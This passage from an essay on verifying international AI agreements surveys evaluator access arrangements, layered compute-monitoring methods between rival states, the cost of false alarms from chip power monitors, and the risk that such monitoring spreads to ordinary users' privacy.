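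OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give evaluators much less access than employees have. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

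Evaluators can sometimes study how people use a model without reading their conversations. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which METR and two university laboratories each studied about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's models. They never received the raw transcripts, and the pilot released only aggregate findings. A regulator could use a similar arrangement, but it would still depend on the company to supply a genuine sample.

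### Rival states

A confidentiality law offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service, so if the verifier is a rival government, the operator has to make sure that secrets physically can't leave. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers. Each would give inspectors different information.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
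| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the AI chips | Which code, data and weights produced each result | Attackers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | A sample of the data that chips exchange | The strongest taps require redesigned hardware, and analysis requires unencrypted data or the key |
| Physical sensors, with partial recomputation | Power use and similar signals, plus the declared work itself | Measurements are imprecise, and the operator might fake its records |
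| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to agreed questions, and perhaps secrets let slip | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies can obtain, with no agreed limit | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The raw records in the first three layers would be at least as revealing as anything a spy could steal. Baker and colleagues therefore want machines to analyse these records in isolation and release very little, perhaps only whether the operator complied.

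*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a proposal for a neutral datacentre that both sides would build and guard. As in other recomputation schemes, the operator would commit to its records first and load them for checking later. The verifier would supply its own tests, and only the results would leave the datacentre.

The tests may have to stay secret so that the operator can't prepare for them. But then the operator can't check whether a test is designed to extract the operator's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the approved program could let a test run the model without reading individual weights, and could limit the result to "pass" or "fail". Cankaya's system has a similar purpose but puts the checking computers inside the operator's datacentre, so the records never leave the building.

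MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of a longer report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes some simpler measures. Inspectors could visit datacentres to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. These visits could start almost immediately, and would reveal a site's size and location but not its model weights. MIRI also suggests giving verifiers temporary access to sample workloads so they can learn what permitted work looks like from outside. This would expose more at the start but could make later monitoring less intrusive.

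Countries would also have to decide who judges the evidence. A fixed program leaks the least information, but its developers have to anticipate every kind of violation. A human inspector can investigate something unexpected but will remember what they saw, so Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of physically isolating volunteer inspectors. An AI auditor could follow up on surprises and then have its memory erased, but nobody knows when such systems will be reliable enough. Harack and colleagues raise the option of automating the checks and reserving human judgement for rare, ambiguous cases.

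The reports differ on how soon the technical layers could work. Harack and colleagues think that countries could verify rules on datacentre computing within a few years, and that equipment outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, especially about security inside the chips. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues' caution seems justified, given the memory attacks on enclaves disclosed in 2025 and the number of untested parts in Cankaya's design. Harack and colleagues include continuous physical monitoring in their plan to prevent such attacks, but this would require inspectors or cameras wherever the chips are.

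The layers that rely on people could be ready much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, so hiding a comparable project would require many people to keep quiet. These layers reduce employees' privacy. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. The layers may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people know what a company is doing.

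An early agreement between rivals would therefore probably have to rely on chip counts, whistleblowers and intelligence, perhaps with power meters on large buildings. None of these requires inspectors to see weights or conversations. But they can't show exactly which model a datacentre is running, so an agreement that depends on knowing that would have to wait for better equipment.

### What false alarms would cost

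An operator gives up privacy to clear a false alarm, and gives up more when the verifier's response is more severe. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to an ambiguous sign, from mild to severe: asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding that a cluster pause, or imposing partial penalties. An alarm from a simple current sensor could end with inspectors reading logs, so a verifier who wanted those logs would have a reason to prefer an oversensitive detector.

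Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce

10,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day.

If an inspector could clear each one in 15 minutes, the work would require about 850 people on eight-hour shifts, three times as many inspectors as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The calculation is very crude because it rests on a single alarm. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 700 to 150,000 false alarms a day, and even this range assumes that every chip behaves like the one Kimpson tested, which was mostly idle. For busy chips, the results are compatible with anything from no false alarms to more than a million a day across 10,000 chips.

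Pooling evidence across chips could help a lot, because a large training run uses many chips at once. At Kimpson's rate, a chip has about one chance in 528 of raising a false alarm in any minute, so 10,000 chips would average about 19 a minute. If the errors were independent, 50 or more chips would raise false alarms in the same minute only about once in 800 years. A hidden training run that started on 1,000 chips together should easily set off more than 50 alarms. The verifier could therefore investigate only when at least 50 alarms coincide. It would miss small training runs, but that matters little if the agreement covers only work on thousands of chips.

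However, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because chips in one datacentre often run the same model and receive the same software update. If the update changes their power pattern, thousands of chips could trigger false alarms within a minute. The operator could prevent this by supplying new reference recordings before each update, though it would give up some more privacy.

Pooling would also protect privacy, because the verifier would need only the number of chips raising an alarm, and the encrypted addition used in *Penrose* could compute that total.

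### Could the monitoring spread to ordinary users?

People who object to this kind of monitoring can accept that the first system would be narrow and still worry that, once every large datacentre has sensors, logs and a channel to the government, a later government could use them for something else.

This concern has precedents. In 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers, not just those training large models. Heim and colleagues report criticism that the rule would invade privacy without doing much to stop cyberattacks, and they limit their own proposal to the largest users. They also note that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services when asked.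 Governments could likewise order cloud companies to hand over any records they keep for AI oversight.

Supporters reply that designers can limit the monitoring. Baker and colleagues would apply it only to operators that use thousands of high-end chips for months, far beyond the scale of any individual or small business. They would also require several parties to approve any use of a mechanism that can switch chips off.

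This threshold may be hard to maintain. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small datacentres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to monitor small sites too. They add that an agreement might have to cover the most powerful gaming GPUs. MIRI expects that countries will have to monitor less powerful chips as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can work indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences while only the largest operators have the newest capabilities.

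A threshold based on the number of chips also doesn't protect the privacy of people who use a large operator's service. A student who asks a chatbot for advice owns no AI chips, but the conversation takes place in the kind of datacentre that inspectors would monitor. The student's privacy therefore depends on the verification method, because a log kept for recomputation contains every word of the conversation, while a building meter can't reveal it.

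Verdict-only outputs help protect privacy if the question is fixed and harmless. The answer to "Did the declared model write this sample of answers?" reveals almost nothing about the model's users. But a one-word answer to "Did anyone in this city ask about the protest?" could put someone in prison. Limiting the number of bits in the output is therefore not enough. The operator, or someone who represents its users, must also be able to refuse the question.

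Zero-knowledge proofs give the operator the most control, because the operator decides which statements to prove. A company could prove that its approved model wrote a particular answer without giving a government any access to its systems. But providing proofs may not stay voluntary if regulators or large customers come to expect them. The company could then prove that the approved model answered the verifier's own test prompts. This would keep users' conversations out of the check, but it would not show which model those users received.
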